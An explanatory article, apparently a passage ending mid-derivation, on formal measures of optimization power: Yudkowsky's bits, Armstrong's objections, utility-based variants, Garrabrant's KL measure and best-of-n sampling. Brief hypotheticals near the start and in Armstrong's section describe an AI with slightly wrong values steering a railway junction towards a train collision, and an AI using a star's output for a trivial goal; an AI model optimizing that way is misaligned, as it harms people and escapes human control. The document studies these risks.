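# Formal definitions and measures of optimization power

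## Background: outcomes, orderings and bits

In the theory of agents and in AI safety research, optimization means steering part of the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard and would seldom come about otherwise. A chess program steers the board towards positions where it has won, and a thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees. Optimization power is the strength of this steering. Most attempts to define the two terms exactly come from agent foundations, a small field that looks for mathematical theories of goals and agency. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page from one research group in the field, reports that researchers accept the concept as central to AI safety but disagree about what it is, both formally and intuitively.

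Optimization is hard to define partly because people apply the word to things with little obvious in common. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, starts by asking what connects two examples of it: a program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction and an engineer who raises the output of a nail factory. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* adds feedback loops, human beings and biological evolution, which has no explicit target.

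Arguments about AI risk depend on how strong the optimizer is, so they need more than the word "optimization". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, points out that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future can neither help nor harm humanity very much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls for a limit on optimization pressure (roughly, how hard training pushes an AI system towards its objective), arguing that nobody can locate in advance the point at which human control fails. Setting such a limit requires some way to measure the pressure. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, include a number for optimizing power, k, in their model. One of their examples is a railway junction with four possible settings. The AI in charge values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains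 collide. Suppose the four settings start out equally likely and the AI shifts the odds by the paper's "Boltzmann" rule, which multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(k × value) and then rescales. If the AI's values stay the same and only k changes, the chance of a crash is 25% for k = 0, about 31% for k = 1, 70% for k = 10 and over 99% for k = 50.

### Outcomes, orderings and utilities

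An outcome is one way in which things could turn out, and the description can be as fine or as coarse as the purpose demands: the position of every atom in a car, or only whether the car starts. Grouping detailed states into broader outcomes goes by the name of coarse-graining. Eight outcomes are enough to show how most of the mathematics works:

Ω = {X0, X1, X2, X3, X4, X5, X6, X7}

Let X0 be the worst and X7 the best. That ranking is a preference ordering,

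X0 ≺ X1 ≺ … ≺ X7,

where ≺ means "ranks below". An ordering of this kind has to cover every pair of outcomes, and it has to be transitive: if X2 ranks below X3 and X3 below X4, then X2 ranks below X4. It may contain ties. Someone who tosses three coins and wants heads also faces eight outcomes, but these fall into four classes, because three of the sequences contain exactly one head and another three contain exactly two.

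A preference ordering does not require a mind that prefers anything. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another of Dovetail's pages, applies the idea to a ball rolling down a hill, using an ordering that ranks lower positions above higher ones.

An ordering omits how much better X7 is than X6, which matters for some choices. Suppose an agent can either have X6 for certain or toss a fair coin for X7 or X0. If the outcomes X0 to X7 are worth 0 to 7 respectively, the coin toss is worth 3.5 on average and the agent should take X6. If X7 is instead worth 100 and the other values stay the same, the ordering is unchanged, but the coin toss is now worth 50 on average and the agent should choose it. A utility function u assigns such a value u(x) to each outcome x, so that ranking gambles by their average value, called expected utility, matches the agent's own ranking.

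The numbers carry less meaning than they seem to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few weak conditions of rationality acts as if it maximized expected utility. But as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) stresses, their theorem settles the utility function only up to a shift and a positive rescaling:

u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0

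Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Doubling the second set of utilities above and adding 10 changes the utilities of X0, X6 and X7 from 0, 6 and 100 to 10, 22 and 210. The agent still tosses the coin, which now has an expected utility of 110, against 22 for X6. The ratio of X7's utility to X6's falls from about 17 to about 9.5 even though the agent's preferences are the same, so that ratio carries no information about the agent. The difference between X6 and X7 is still about 16 times the difference between X0 and X6 (94 against 6 before the change, 188 against 12 after it). Only ratios of utility differences stay the same. A measure of optimization that used utilities in any other way would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of units.

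Researchers disagree about whether a measure should use utilities at all. Altair uses only an ordering, on the view that utilities are for deciding between uncertain prospects, while *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a formula that gives more credit when the outcome achieved is nearly as good as the best one.

### Probability and information

To say that an optimizer made a difference, one needs some idea of what would have happened without it. The default distribution, or baseline, expresses this idea as a probability p(x) for each outcome, with

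p(x) ≥ 0 and Σ p(x) = 1

In the running example, each of the eight outcomes has probability 1/8 by default. Any effect the optimizer has appears as a change from these probabilities.

Information theory measures such departures, and it starts from single events. On learning that an event of probability P has happened, one gains

−log₂ P bits

of information. The news that the outcome was X7 carries 3 bits. The news that it was X6 or better carries 2 bits, since that event has probability 1/4, and "X4 or better" carries just 1. Each further bit halves the probability. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which he set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is this number for the event "at least as good as what actually happened".

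We use a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and it is convenient if their information adds. Baez (2024) proves in *What is Entropy?* that any measure of information that falls as probability rises and adds over independent events must be a logarithm, though its base can be chosen freely. Base 2 gives bits, a word that Shannon (1948) credits to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Base e gives natural units, now usually called nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 3 bits for X7 are about 2.08 nats.

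Entropy is the average amount of information one gains on learning the outcome:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. Its maximum for n outcomes is log₂ n, and the default distribution in the example, with eight outcomes, reaches this maximum of 3 bits. If an imperfect optimizer makes X7 come about half the time and the other seven outcomes have probability 1/14 each, the new distribution, q, has an entropy of about 2.40 bits. The entropy is lower because an observer who knows about the optimizer has less left to learn from seeing the outcome.

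The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions directly:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

One can read the KL divergence as the average extra surprise of a person who expects p when the outcomes follow q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For the imperfect optimizer it is about 0.60 bits. Swapping p and q gives about 0.46 bits, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and anyone who reports one has to give its direction. Neither entropy nor KL divergence depends on the preference ordering. If the process had favoured X0, the worst outcome, to the same degree, all these figures would be the same. Baez makes a similar point about a weather forecast, whose entropy depends on the probabilities and not on the amounts of rain, or even on whether the forecast is about rain or income.

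Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. Write X for the outcome and Y for some signal about it:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the outcome X follows the default distribution and a signal Y indicates whether it lies in the better half, X4 to X7. The signal cuts the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the signal is wrong a quarter of the time, the mutual information drops to about 0.19 bits. Knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by the same amount as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. *Entropy and Graphs* (2013) gives an equivalent formula, in which mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent.

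### States, attractors and basins

Everything so far describes results. Some definitions of optimization look instead at how a system moves, and they borrow their vocabulary from the theory of dynamical systems. A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next:

s(t+1) = F(s(t))

The sequence of states that follows from a given start is a trajectory.

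A ball in a valley, with enough friction that it does not roll back and forth forever, settles at the lowest point. In a simple model, its distance from that point halves every second, so a ball that starts 8 metres away is 4 metres away after one second and 2 metres away after two. If somebody then pushes it back out to 6 metres, it returns to 3 metres and then 1.5, so the push only delays it slightly. The lowest point is an attractor, a state (or in other systems a set of states) towards which trajectories converge. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead there. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) uses the example of a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point from any start. Most basins, however, have an edge, and a ball placed beyond the rim of the valley rolls somewhere else. Flint builds on this picture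 by defining an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide basin to a small target set despite disturbances.

The valley can be divided by height into eight zones, one for each outcome, with X7 the lowest. The zones are sized so that a ball dropped at random is equally likely to land in each. The ball always ends in X7, but an observer who cannot see the ground might expect it to stay roughly where it lands, which gives the default distribution of 1/8 per zone. Altair describes a similar case in which space probes land on a foggy planet and, to their senders' surprise, gather at the bottoms of craters nobody knew about.

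### Four questions about optimization

People who disagree about optimization are often answering different questions. Whether a system optimizes at all depends on the definition of optimization, which a formula for its strength does not provide. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers the analogy that every object has some length, but nobody would define an object as a thing that has length. By the commenter's own definition, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering.

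What the system optimizes for is a separate question, and the answer is an ordering or a target set. The designers of a chess program know it in advance. With an animal or an unfamiliar machine, an observer has to infer it from behaviour, and Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer the ordering and then checking whether it helps to predict the rest. Without such a check, one could declare whatever a system happened to do to be its target and conclude that the system hit it perfectly. *Defining optimization*, also from Dovetail, counts this among the difficult cases that a good definition has to resolve, but does not regard it as a serious threat.

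Most writers use "optimization power" to mean how strongly a system optimizes. An ordering can show that two trajectories both climb, but comparing their strength typically also requires a probability distribution or a utility function. Dovetail's list of possible meanings of strength includes the number of bits, the system's robustness to disturbance, its expected utility, and its retargetability, which is how easily a small change makes it optimize for something else. Dovetail reserves the term "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

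Suppose one process tries all eight outcomes and keeps the best, and another goes straight to X7. Any measure based only on the result gives them the same score, although the first did eight times as much work. Yudkowsky proposes dividing optimization power by the resources used, and calls intelligence "efficient optimization". By this definition, evolution is unintelligent by human standards because it uses so much more time and material than engineers do, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. One reader of the essay added that if nobody counts the evaluations, the time or the resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

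## Measuring optimization by how improbable the outcome is

Let P(y ⪰ x) be the default probability that the outcome y ranks level with x or above it. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ⪰ x)

In the running example of eight equally likely outcomes, X7 scores 3 bits, X6 scores 2, X5 about 1.42 and X4 exactly 1. X0 scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst one. Someone who draws outcomes at random from the default distribution needs 2^OP draws on average to do as well. Matching X6 takes four draws, and hitting the 20-bit target that Yudkowsky gives as an example in *Optimization* takes about a million. Many real cases would take far more. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

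### The zero point and additivity

A score of 0 bits does not mean that optimization is absent. If there is no optimizer and the outcome is a plain draw from the default distribution, the average score over the eight outcomes is

(3 + 2 + 1.42 + 1 + 0.68 + 0.42 + 0.19 + 0) / 8 ≈ 1.09 bits

The lowest possible score is 0, which only a process that always produces the worst outcome receives. The average score for pure chance also depends on the coarse-graining. It is 0.5 bits for two equally likely outcomes and approaches 1.44 bits (one nat) as the number of equally likely outcomes grows. For three coin tosses ranked by the number of heads, where several sequences tie, it is about 0.82 bits.

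Altair's *Draft* mentions this in a footnote. Altair would prefer the average state to score zero and the worst state to score less than zero, but thinks that the difference between two states matters more than the score of either:

OP(x′) − OP(x)

Altair calls this relative optimization and compares it to voltage, which is also defined only between two points. Moving from X4 to X6 gains 1 bit, and moving from X7 to X6 loses 1 bit. If the starting and final states are both drawn at random from the same distribution, the average difference is zero, as it should be.

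Without an optimizer, outcomes follow the default distribution, and the probability of scoring k bits or more is at most 2^−k. A score of 10 bits or more therefore has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

Scores add across independent processes if "at least as good" means at least as good in each process separately. Suppose an optimizer hits a target with default probability 1/4 in one process and a target with default probability 1/8 in another. The chance of doing at least as well in both is 1/32, so the joint score is 5 bits, the sum of 2 and 3. Judging each process separately is not a complete preference ordering, because it does not rank a good result in the first process and a bad one in the second against the reverse. An optimizer that can trade one process off against the other needs a complete ordering, and more combinations then count as at least as good. For example,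 take two copies of the eight outcomes and rank each pair by the sum of its two positions. If the optimizer achieves X6 in the first copy and X7 in the second, three of the 64 pairs are at least as good, so the score is about 4.4 bits instead of 5.

### The score as evidence

Yudkowsky also interprets the score in Bayesian terms: it measures how much the outcome would surprise an observer who believed no optimizer was present. He concludes that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimizer.

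A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's formula repeats the fallacy behind p-values. Comparing two hypotheses requires the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The formula instead uses a tail probability, the probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome, which includes better outcomes that did not happen. In the commenter's example, we know in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 draws.

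The two quantities can also differ in less extreme cases. The imperfect optimizer of the previous section brings about X7 half the time and each of the other seven outcomes with probability 1/14. If X7 occurs, the likelihood ratio is (1/2)/(1/8) = 4, which is 2 bits of evidence for the optimizer, while the score is 3. If X6 occurs, the ratio is (1/14)/(1/8), or about 0.57, which is 0.8 bits of evidence *against* the optimizer, but the score is still 2.

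The commenter grants that the reading works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. Each additional bit is half as likely to occur by chance, so the likelihood ratio would then double with every bit, as Yudkowsky's reading requires. But there is no obvious reason to expect optimizers to be distributed this evenly.

### Armstrong's problems

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked through several problems with the measure in 2012. One is that the score grows with the number of possible bad outcomes, even when avoiding them takes no skill. Suppose an agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers small numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10^10 possible numbers and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same obvious answer.

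Weighting outcomes by their default probability, instead of just counting them, helps somewhat. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break. By counting, anything that leaves physics intact is an extremely powerful optimizer. With a sensible default distribution, the extra outcomes have almost no probability and do not affect the score. The printer is a harder case. If it prints random digits by default, long numbers are likely even without the agent, and 66 bits is the right answer by the definition. Whether that counts as a defect depends on whether random digits were a reasonable default.

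The score also depends on an optimizer's position in the world. A foolish king can bring about things that a brilliant peasant cannot, so the king has more optimization power. Armstrong accepts this because the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it might be in other circumstances. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects, and describes two adjacent buttons, one of which produces the best possible world by the agent's standards while the other produces a taco. Both are equally easy for the agent to press, but their scores are vastly different. This commenter wants a measure of how hard a goal is for a particular agent in a particular environment, which Yudkowsky's formula does not provide.

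A system's goals also affect its score. Armstrong compares a system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical one that wants to write a brilliant sonnet while living in the Andromeda galaxy. The second system falls short of its highest goal and so has a lower score, although it is plausibly more dangerous. Easy goals limit the score, because an optimizer can't score more bits than the improbability of its best outcome. If an AI wants only to stop one fair coin from landing heads, it can score at most 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then uses the whole output of a star to make sure it is gone.

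Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises a related worry about AI risk. The number of bits measures how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. If an AI finds a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, nobody has much to fear from it. Some commenters replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a flaw in the measure. If solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99, a single bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That seems right, but it also means one cannot infer the size of an AI's effects from its bits without knowing how value is distributed over the outcomes.

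The most troublesome of Armstrong's problems concerns uncertain results. Suppose an optimizer can do no better than a 50% chance of X7 and a 50% chance of X4. The average of the two scores is 2 bits. If optimization power behaved like entropy, one would add another bit for the uncertainty, and the gamble would score 3 bits, as much as X7 with certainty, which is absurd. Without the extra bit, the gamble scores the same as X6. But if X7 has a utility of ten trillion and the other utilities stay between 0 and 6, the gamble is far better than X6. If X6's utility is then raised to ten trillion minus one, X6 is far better than the gamble. The scores are the same in both cases because the ranking of the eight outcomes hasn't changed.

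Armstrong also tried treating every probabilistic mixture of the eight outcomes as an outcome itself, with all mixtures equally likely. Getting X7 for certain is then a single point in a continuous space, so its probability is zero and its score is infinite. If a gamble's score is still the average of its outcomes' scores, a gamble that yields X7 with probability 10^−1000 and X0 otherwise also has an infinite score, even though nearly every other mixture is better.

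One can avoid this by scoring each mixture directly, instead of averaging, by the share of mixtures that are at least as good. But an ordering of the eight outcomes does not determine which mixtures are at least as good. Yudkowsky had already said in *Optimization* that judging a mind by probabilistic outcomes requires a utility function, and that one could then ask how many possible plans have equal or greater expected utility. Also, if the mind being judged makes better predictions than the observer, the observer will underestimate the quality of its plans.

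The idea remained in use despite these difficulties. The opening post of *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) complains that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relies on the term without properly defining it, and asks whether anyone has made progress. Armstrong replied that optimization power was a good informal concept, and better than "intelligence", as long as nobody took it too literally.

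### Attempts to use utilities

In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair described how an ordering of outcomes leaves out how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Suppose two optimizers achieve outcomes of the same utility, and the default probability of doing at least as well is the same for both. They get equal scores even if the first missed enormously better outcomes while the second got close to the best available, or if one avoided catastrophes that the other never faced.

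*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair Yudkowsky's formula by counting utility upwards from the worst outcome, w. Instead of the share of default *probability* that lies at x or above, it takes the share of default *expected utility*:

OP_w(x) = −log₂ [ Σ_{y ⪰ x} p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) / Σ_y p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) ]

If X0 to X7 have utilities 0 to 7, X7 provides 7/28 of the total and scores 2 bits, and X6 scores about 1.11 bits. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the scores, because the formula uses only ratios of utility differences.

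The formula depends on the worst outcome, w, even if w is imaginary. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1000 and a default probability of zero changes X7's score to 2.995 bits and X6's to 1.996. In *Optimisation Measures*, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) reject the formula because of this sensitivity, but they get its direction wrong when they write that a bad enough imaginary outcome makes the score arbitrarily small. As u(w) falls, the differences u(y) − u(w) become almost equal and cancel out, so the correction for utilities disappears and the formula approaches Yudkowsky's.

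Altair's own attempt in 2012 looked at how fast expected utility, EU, changes over time. Altair wanted optimization power to be positive when EU rises and negative when it falls. A constant power should also make EU grow exponentially, on the view that optimizers naturally improve themselves and get better and better returns. The plain rate of change, EU′, fails the second test, since a constant rate gives only steady growth. EU′/EU passes it but has the wrong sign when EU is negative: a fall from −10 to −11 counts as positive optimization. So Altair tentatively suggested

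OP = EU′ / |EU|

and admitted that the absolute value looked ad hoc.

This ratio depends on where the zero of utility lies. A version that compares an outcome with the default, instead of following EU through time, divides the outcome's gain over the default expected utility by that expected utility. With utilities from 0 to 7, the default is worth 3.5 on average and X7 scores 3.5/3.5 = 1. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but lowers X7's score to 3.5/13.5, or about 0.26. Subtracting 3.5 from the original utilities makes the default expected utility zero, so the formula requires division by zero. Altair argued that utility might have a natural zero at the point where an optimizer has no resources and can do nothing. One commenter replied that this confuses the value of the present state of the world with the resources for reaching better ones. The commenter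 also thought that exponential growth should take growing optimization power, and would have been content with plain EU′.

Others proposed subtracting the average utility under the default distribution from the outcome's utility, then dividing by the standard deviation of utility under that distribution. This gives 1.53 for X7 and 1.09 for X6, whatever scale the utilities are on. If there is a maximum utility, one can instead divide by the difference between the maximum and the default average, which gives 1 for X7 and 0.71 for X6. Under both formulas, an outcome drawn from the default distribution scores zero on average. Neither formula gives a result in bits, and both only change the zero and the unit of expected utility.

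### Six requirements and what they force

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed that this is no accident. They wrote down what they wanted from a measure OP(p, q, u), where p is the default distribution, q is the distribution an action produces, and u is the utility function. E_q u is the expected utility under q, and r is the distribution another action produces.

1. *Continuity.* The score varies continuously with p, q and u.
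2. *Scaling.* OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
3. *Translation.* OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every β.
4. *Zero for no gain.* OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q u = E_p u.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q u > E_r u.
6. *Convex-linearity.* The score of a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their scores: OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λ OP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ) OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

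They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, and it should not be affected by absurdities such as an impossible outcome with a terrible utility.

The first requirement needs an exception for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Without it, one could scale any utility function down towards a constant without changing its score, and by continuity that score would have to equal the constant function's score, which is zero.

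With that exception, the proof takes only a few steps. Let f(x) be the score for achieving x with certainty. By convex-linearity, the score of any distribution q is the average of f under q. So f attaches a number to each outcome, and the measure ranks distributions by the average of those numbers. By strict monotonicity, this ranking has to agree with the ranking by expected utility. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, f can then differ from u only by a shift and a positive rescaling, so f = a·u + b with a > 0. The fourth requirement makes the average of f under p equal to zero, which fixes b. What remains is

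OP(p, q, u) = (E_q u − E_p u) / s(p, u)

Here s = 1/a is a positive number that does not depend on the action. The scaling, translation and continuity requirements mean that s must scale in proportion to u, stay the same when a constant is added to u, and vary continuously with u. One valid choice of s is the difference between the highest and lowest utility.

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence, not proof, that any measure with the first six properties will lack the seventh, and allow that a subtle choice of s might still lead somewhere. But s is constant within a problem, so the score orders and spaces the available actions exactly as expected utility does, and the choice of s affects only comparisons between problems. We lack clear intuitions about those comparisons. For example, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two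 agents that are identical except for their utility functions, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. It is not obvious whether they are equally good optimizers or the one that succeeds is better.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's possible results, meets only the scaling, translation and convex-linearity requirements. It is not continuous, because the score for X7 drops from 3 bits to 2 when the utility of X6 rises to equal that of X7. It fails the fourth requirement because chance gets a positive score. It also fails strict monotonicity, as an example from mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel shows. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3, so they score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. One action yields the middle outcome for certain, and another yields the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. The first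 action has the higher expected utility (3 against 2) but the lower score (0.58 bits against 0.79).

It is instructive to add a plain draw from the default distribution to the comparison.

| Result | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Worst-outcome version (bits) | Share of plans at least as good (bits) | Expected utility, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0 | 2 | 0.17 |
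| Draw from the default | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Worst or best, 50% each | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.08 |

Yudkowsky's measure and the worst-outcome version both rank the three results in the reverse of the correct order. For example, the gamble scores higher than doing nothing, although it is worse. The column for plans follows the suggestion in *Optimization*. It treats every probabilistic mixture of the three outcomes as an equally likely plan and finds the share with at least as much expected utility as the result being scored. This ranks the results correctly and still gives a score in bits, but getting the best outcome for certain would score infinitely many bits. The last column divides the gain in expected utility by the gap between the highest and lowest utilities.

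If no interesting measure meets all six requirements, one of them has to be dropped. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest convex-linearity, which a proposal by Scott Garrabrant gives up to keep the other five. Strict monotonicity is also questionable. A successful armed robbery may be harder than getting a menial job and still bring in less money, and someone who thinks of optimization as achieving difficult things could reasonably score the robbery higher. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also consider that their search may have been misguided, either because utility functions are already the right way to quantify optimization or because the right way doesn't involve them at all.

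### Orderings or utilities

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair holds that optimization does not involve utilities, and distinguishes it, as the movement of a state up an ordering, from agency, which includes choosing between actions with uncertain results. An agent needs utilities for such choices, as in the earlier example of X6 against a coin toss for X7 or X0. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, involves no such choices because it only moves in whichever direction reduces the error. Natural selection involves none either, since mutations occur and some of their carriers die. If both are optimization, utilities cannot be part of the definition.

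*Order-theoretic optimization* also argues that a theorem that assumes only an ordering is more likely to hold for real systems than one that also assumes utilities, because it makes fewer assumptions about the world.

One commenter replied to Altair that weights might make sense even without an agent. For example, if a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, something like a utility function could describe this tendency. The commenter conceded that inferring utilities from a system's typical behaviour and then using them to measure its power would be rather circular. Altair answered that how often something happens is not a relevant question for the deterministic systems under study, because each starting state has only one trajectory.

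*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) finds difficulties even there. To compare two agents, one has to decide when to look at the result. If the process has no natural end, one might want to judge the whole trajectory, but an ordering doesn't allow averages over time, only such things as the lowest, highest or median state. Judging by the lowest state favours an agent that prevents decline, while judging by the highest favours one that reaches a peak once, even if it doesn't stay there. Altair responded that one never needs to combine states in this way, because once the later states are known, the earlier ones no longer matter.

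The main objection in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* is that an ordering of outcomes is not generally enough to compare agents whose results depend on chance. For example, one agent might achieve X7 or X5 with equal probability, while another achieves X6 nine times out of ten and X4 otherwise. If each outcome's utility matches its number, from 0 to 7, the first agent has a slightly higher expected utility (6 against 5.8). If X4 and X5 are instead worth only 1 and 2, the second does better (5.5 against 4.5). An ordering would be enough if the second agent achieved X6 or X4 with equal probability, because the first would then be at least as likely to reach any given rank or higher, and so would be better on any utilities that fit the ordering.

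*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers using the bits themselves as the values and averaging them, which makes the bits act as a utility function. In the example with three outcomes, this function would assign them 0, 0.58 and 1.58. These numbers follow from the default distribution and the ranking, and don't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. The essay concludes that the purely ordinal concept is of doubtful use if comparing agents always leads back to maximizing some value or reward.

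For uncertain results, this objection seems decisive. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 make the sure thing better than the gamble, while utilities of 0, 1 and 4 make it worse. The ordering is the same in both cases, so no measure based only on the ordering and the probabilities can rank the two options correctly in both. The objection does not affect the original use of Yudkowsky's formula, which measures how often chance would have done as well as a known outcome. Altair has suggested looking for conditions under which an ordering of states also gives an approximate ordering of trajectories, which would remove the need for utilities in those cases.

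## Measuring optimization as distance from a default distribution

Yudkowsky's bits are also a KL divergence. Suppose an optimizer guarantees an outcome at least as good as x but keeps the default proportions among the outcomes that remain. The new distribution q gives each sufficiently good outcome y the probability p(y)/P(y ⪰ x) and gives the others zero. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is then the same for every outcome that can still occur, so

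D(q‖p) = −log₂ P(y ⪰ x) = OP(x)

In the running example, conditioning the default distribution on X6 or better gives X6 and X7 probability 1/2 each. That is four times their default probability, so the KL divergence from the default is 2 bits. Every other distribution that guarantees X6 or better has a larger divergence. For example, making X6 certain takes 3 bits. Yudkowsky's score for an outcome is therefore the smallest KL divergence from the default among distributions that guarantee an outcome at least as good.

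This suggests that we can score an optimizer that guarantees nothing by measuring how far it has moved the probabilities. But the KL divergence alone is not enough, because making X0 certain also gives a divergence of 3 bits.

### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which gives up convex-linearity, counts only as much movement as the result required:

OP_G(p, q, u) = min D(p‖r), over all distributions r with E_r u ≥ E_q u

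The earlier imperfect optimizer brings about X7 half the time and has a D(p‖q) of about 0.46 bits. With utilities from 0 to 7, its expected utility is 5. The distribution closest to the default with the same expected utility is 0.33 bits away. That distribution's probabilities rise gradually, from about 5% for X0 to 35% for X7. The optimizer therefore scores 0.33 bits, and the other 0.13 bits didn't raise its expected utility.

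If expected utility falls below the default's, this formula gives zero, because the default has at least as much expected utility as the actual distribution. To score losses, one subtracts a second term, the smallest divergence D(q‖r) from the actual distribution q to any distribution r with at least as much expected utility as the default.

Garrabrant's formula for gains puts the default distribution first, and the order matters a great deal. Suppose there are only two outcomes, equally likely by default, and an optimizer raises the probability of the better one.

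| Probability of the better outcome | Default first, D(p‖q) (bits) | Default second, D(q‖p) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

If the default distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the optimizer rules out something that could have happened by default. When two outcomes are equally likely by default, each further tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 1.66 bits, so the measure grows without limit as reliability improves. This may be useful for comparing a process that fails once in a hundred times with one that fails once in a thousand, but it also gives infinite optimization power to any lever that always works. If the default is the second argument, certainty of the better outcome scores 1 bit, as in Yudkowsky's measure, and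 the difference between 99% and 99.9% is very small.

The second direction is also convenient because multiplying each default probability by e^(k × utility) and rescaling gives the distribution closest to the default that reaches a given expected utility. This is the "Boltzmann" rule from the railway example. Machine learning mostly uses this direction.

### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2021) looks at distance to a target, whereas Garrabrant measures distance from the default. If outcomes follow a distribution m, the code with the shortest average length uses −log₂ m(x) bits for outcome x, so common outcomes get short descriptions, just as the common letter E is a single dot in Morse code. In a code designed for a world that probably contains a finished house, a pile of lumber has a long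 description and a house has a short one, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

Any utility function on finitely many outcomes defines such a code:

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ_y 2^u(y)

If outcomes actually follow q, the average description length is

−Σ q(x) log₂ m(x) = log₂ [Σ_y 2^u(y)] − E_q u

The first term on the right does not depend on what the optimizer does, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing average description length.

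With utilities from 0 to 7, the sum in the formula is 255. X7 takes 0.99 bits to describe, X0 takes 7.99, and an outcome drawn from the default distribution takes 4.49 on average. An optimizer that makes X7 certain saves 3.5 bits, which equals the gain in expected utility. If we multiply all the utilities by ten, the agent's preferences stay the same, but the saving becomes 35 bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, an extra bit here is just an extra unit of utility, so the equivalence provides no common scale for comparing optimization power across problems.

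What it does provide is an interpretation of utility functions. The average description length equals H(q) + D(q‖m), so an agent that maximizes utility is trying to make the world more predictable and more like the model m. Wentworth also shows how to keep the entropy fixed. If an agent chooses whether a coin or a die decides some result, one can describe the coin toss and the roll as both happening regardless, with the choice only settling which of them counts. The entropy of the full description is then the same either way, and all that remains is to make the world resemble m. (A reader of *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* noted that its KL term has the two distributions in the wrong order.)

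### Best-of-n sampling

In work on language models, KL divergence is a common measure of how hard developers have optimized. The default distribution is the set of probabilities a language model assigns to possible responses to a prompt. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The simplest way to use the reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

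To find the KL divergence, replace each response by its rank t, the share of the default probability that lies on responses with lower reward. If no single response has much probability, t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest of n such ranks is below t with probability t^n, so its density is n·t^(n−1), compared with 1 by default. Hence

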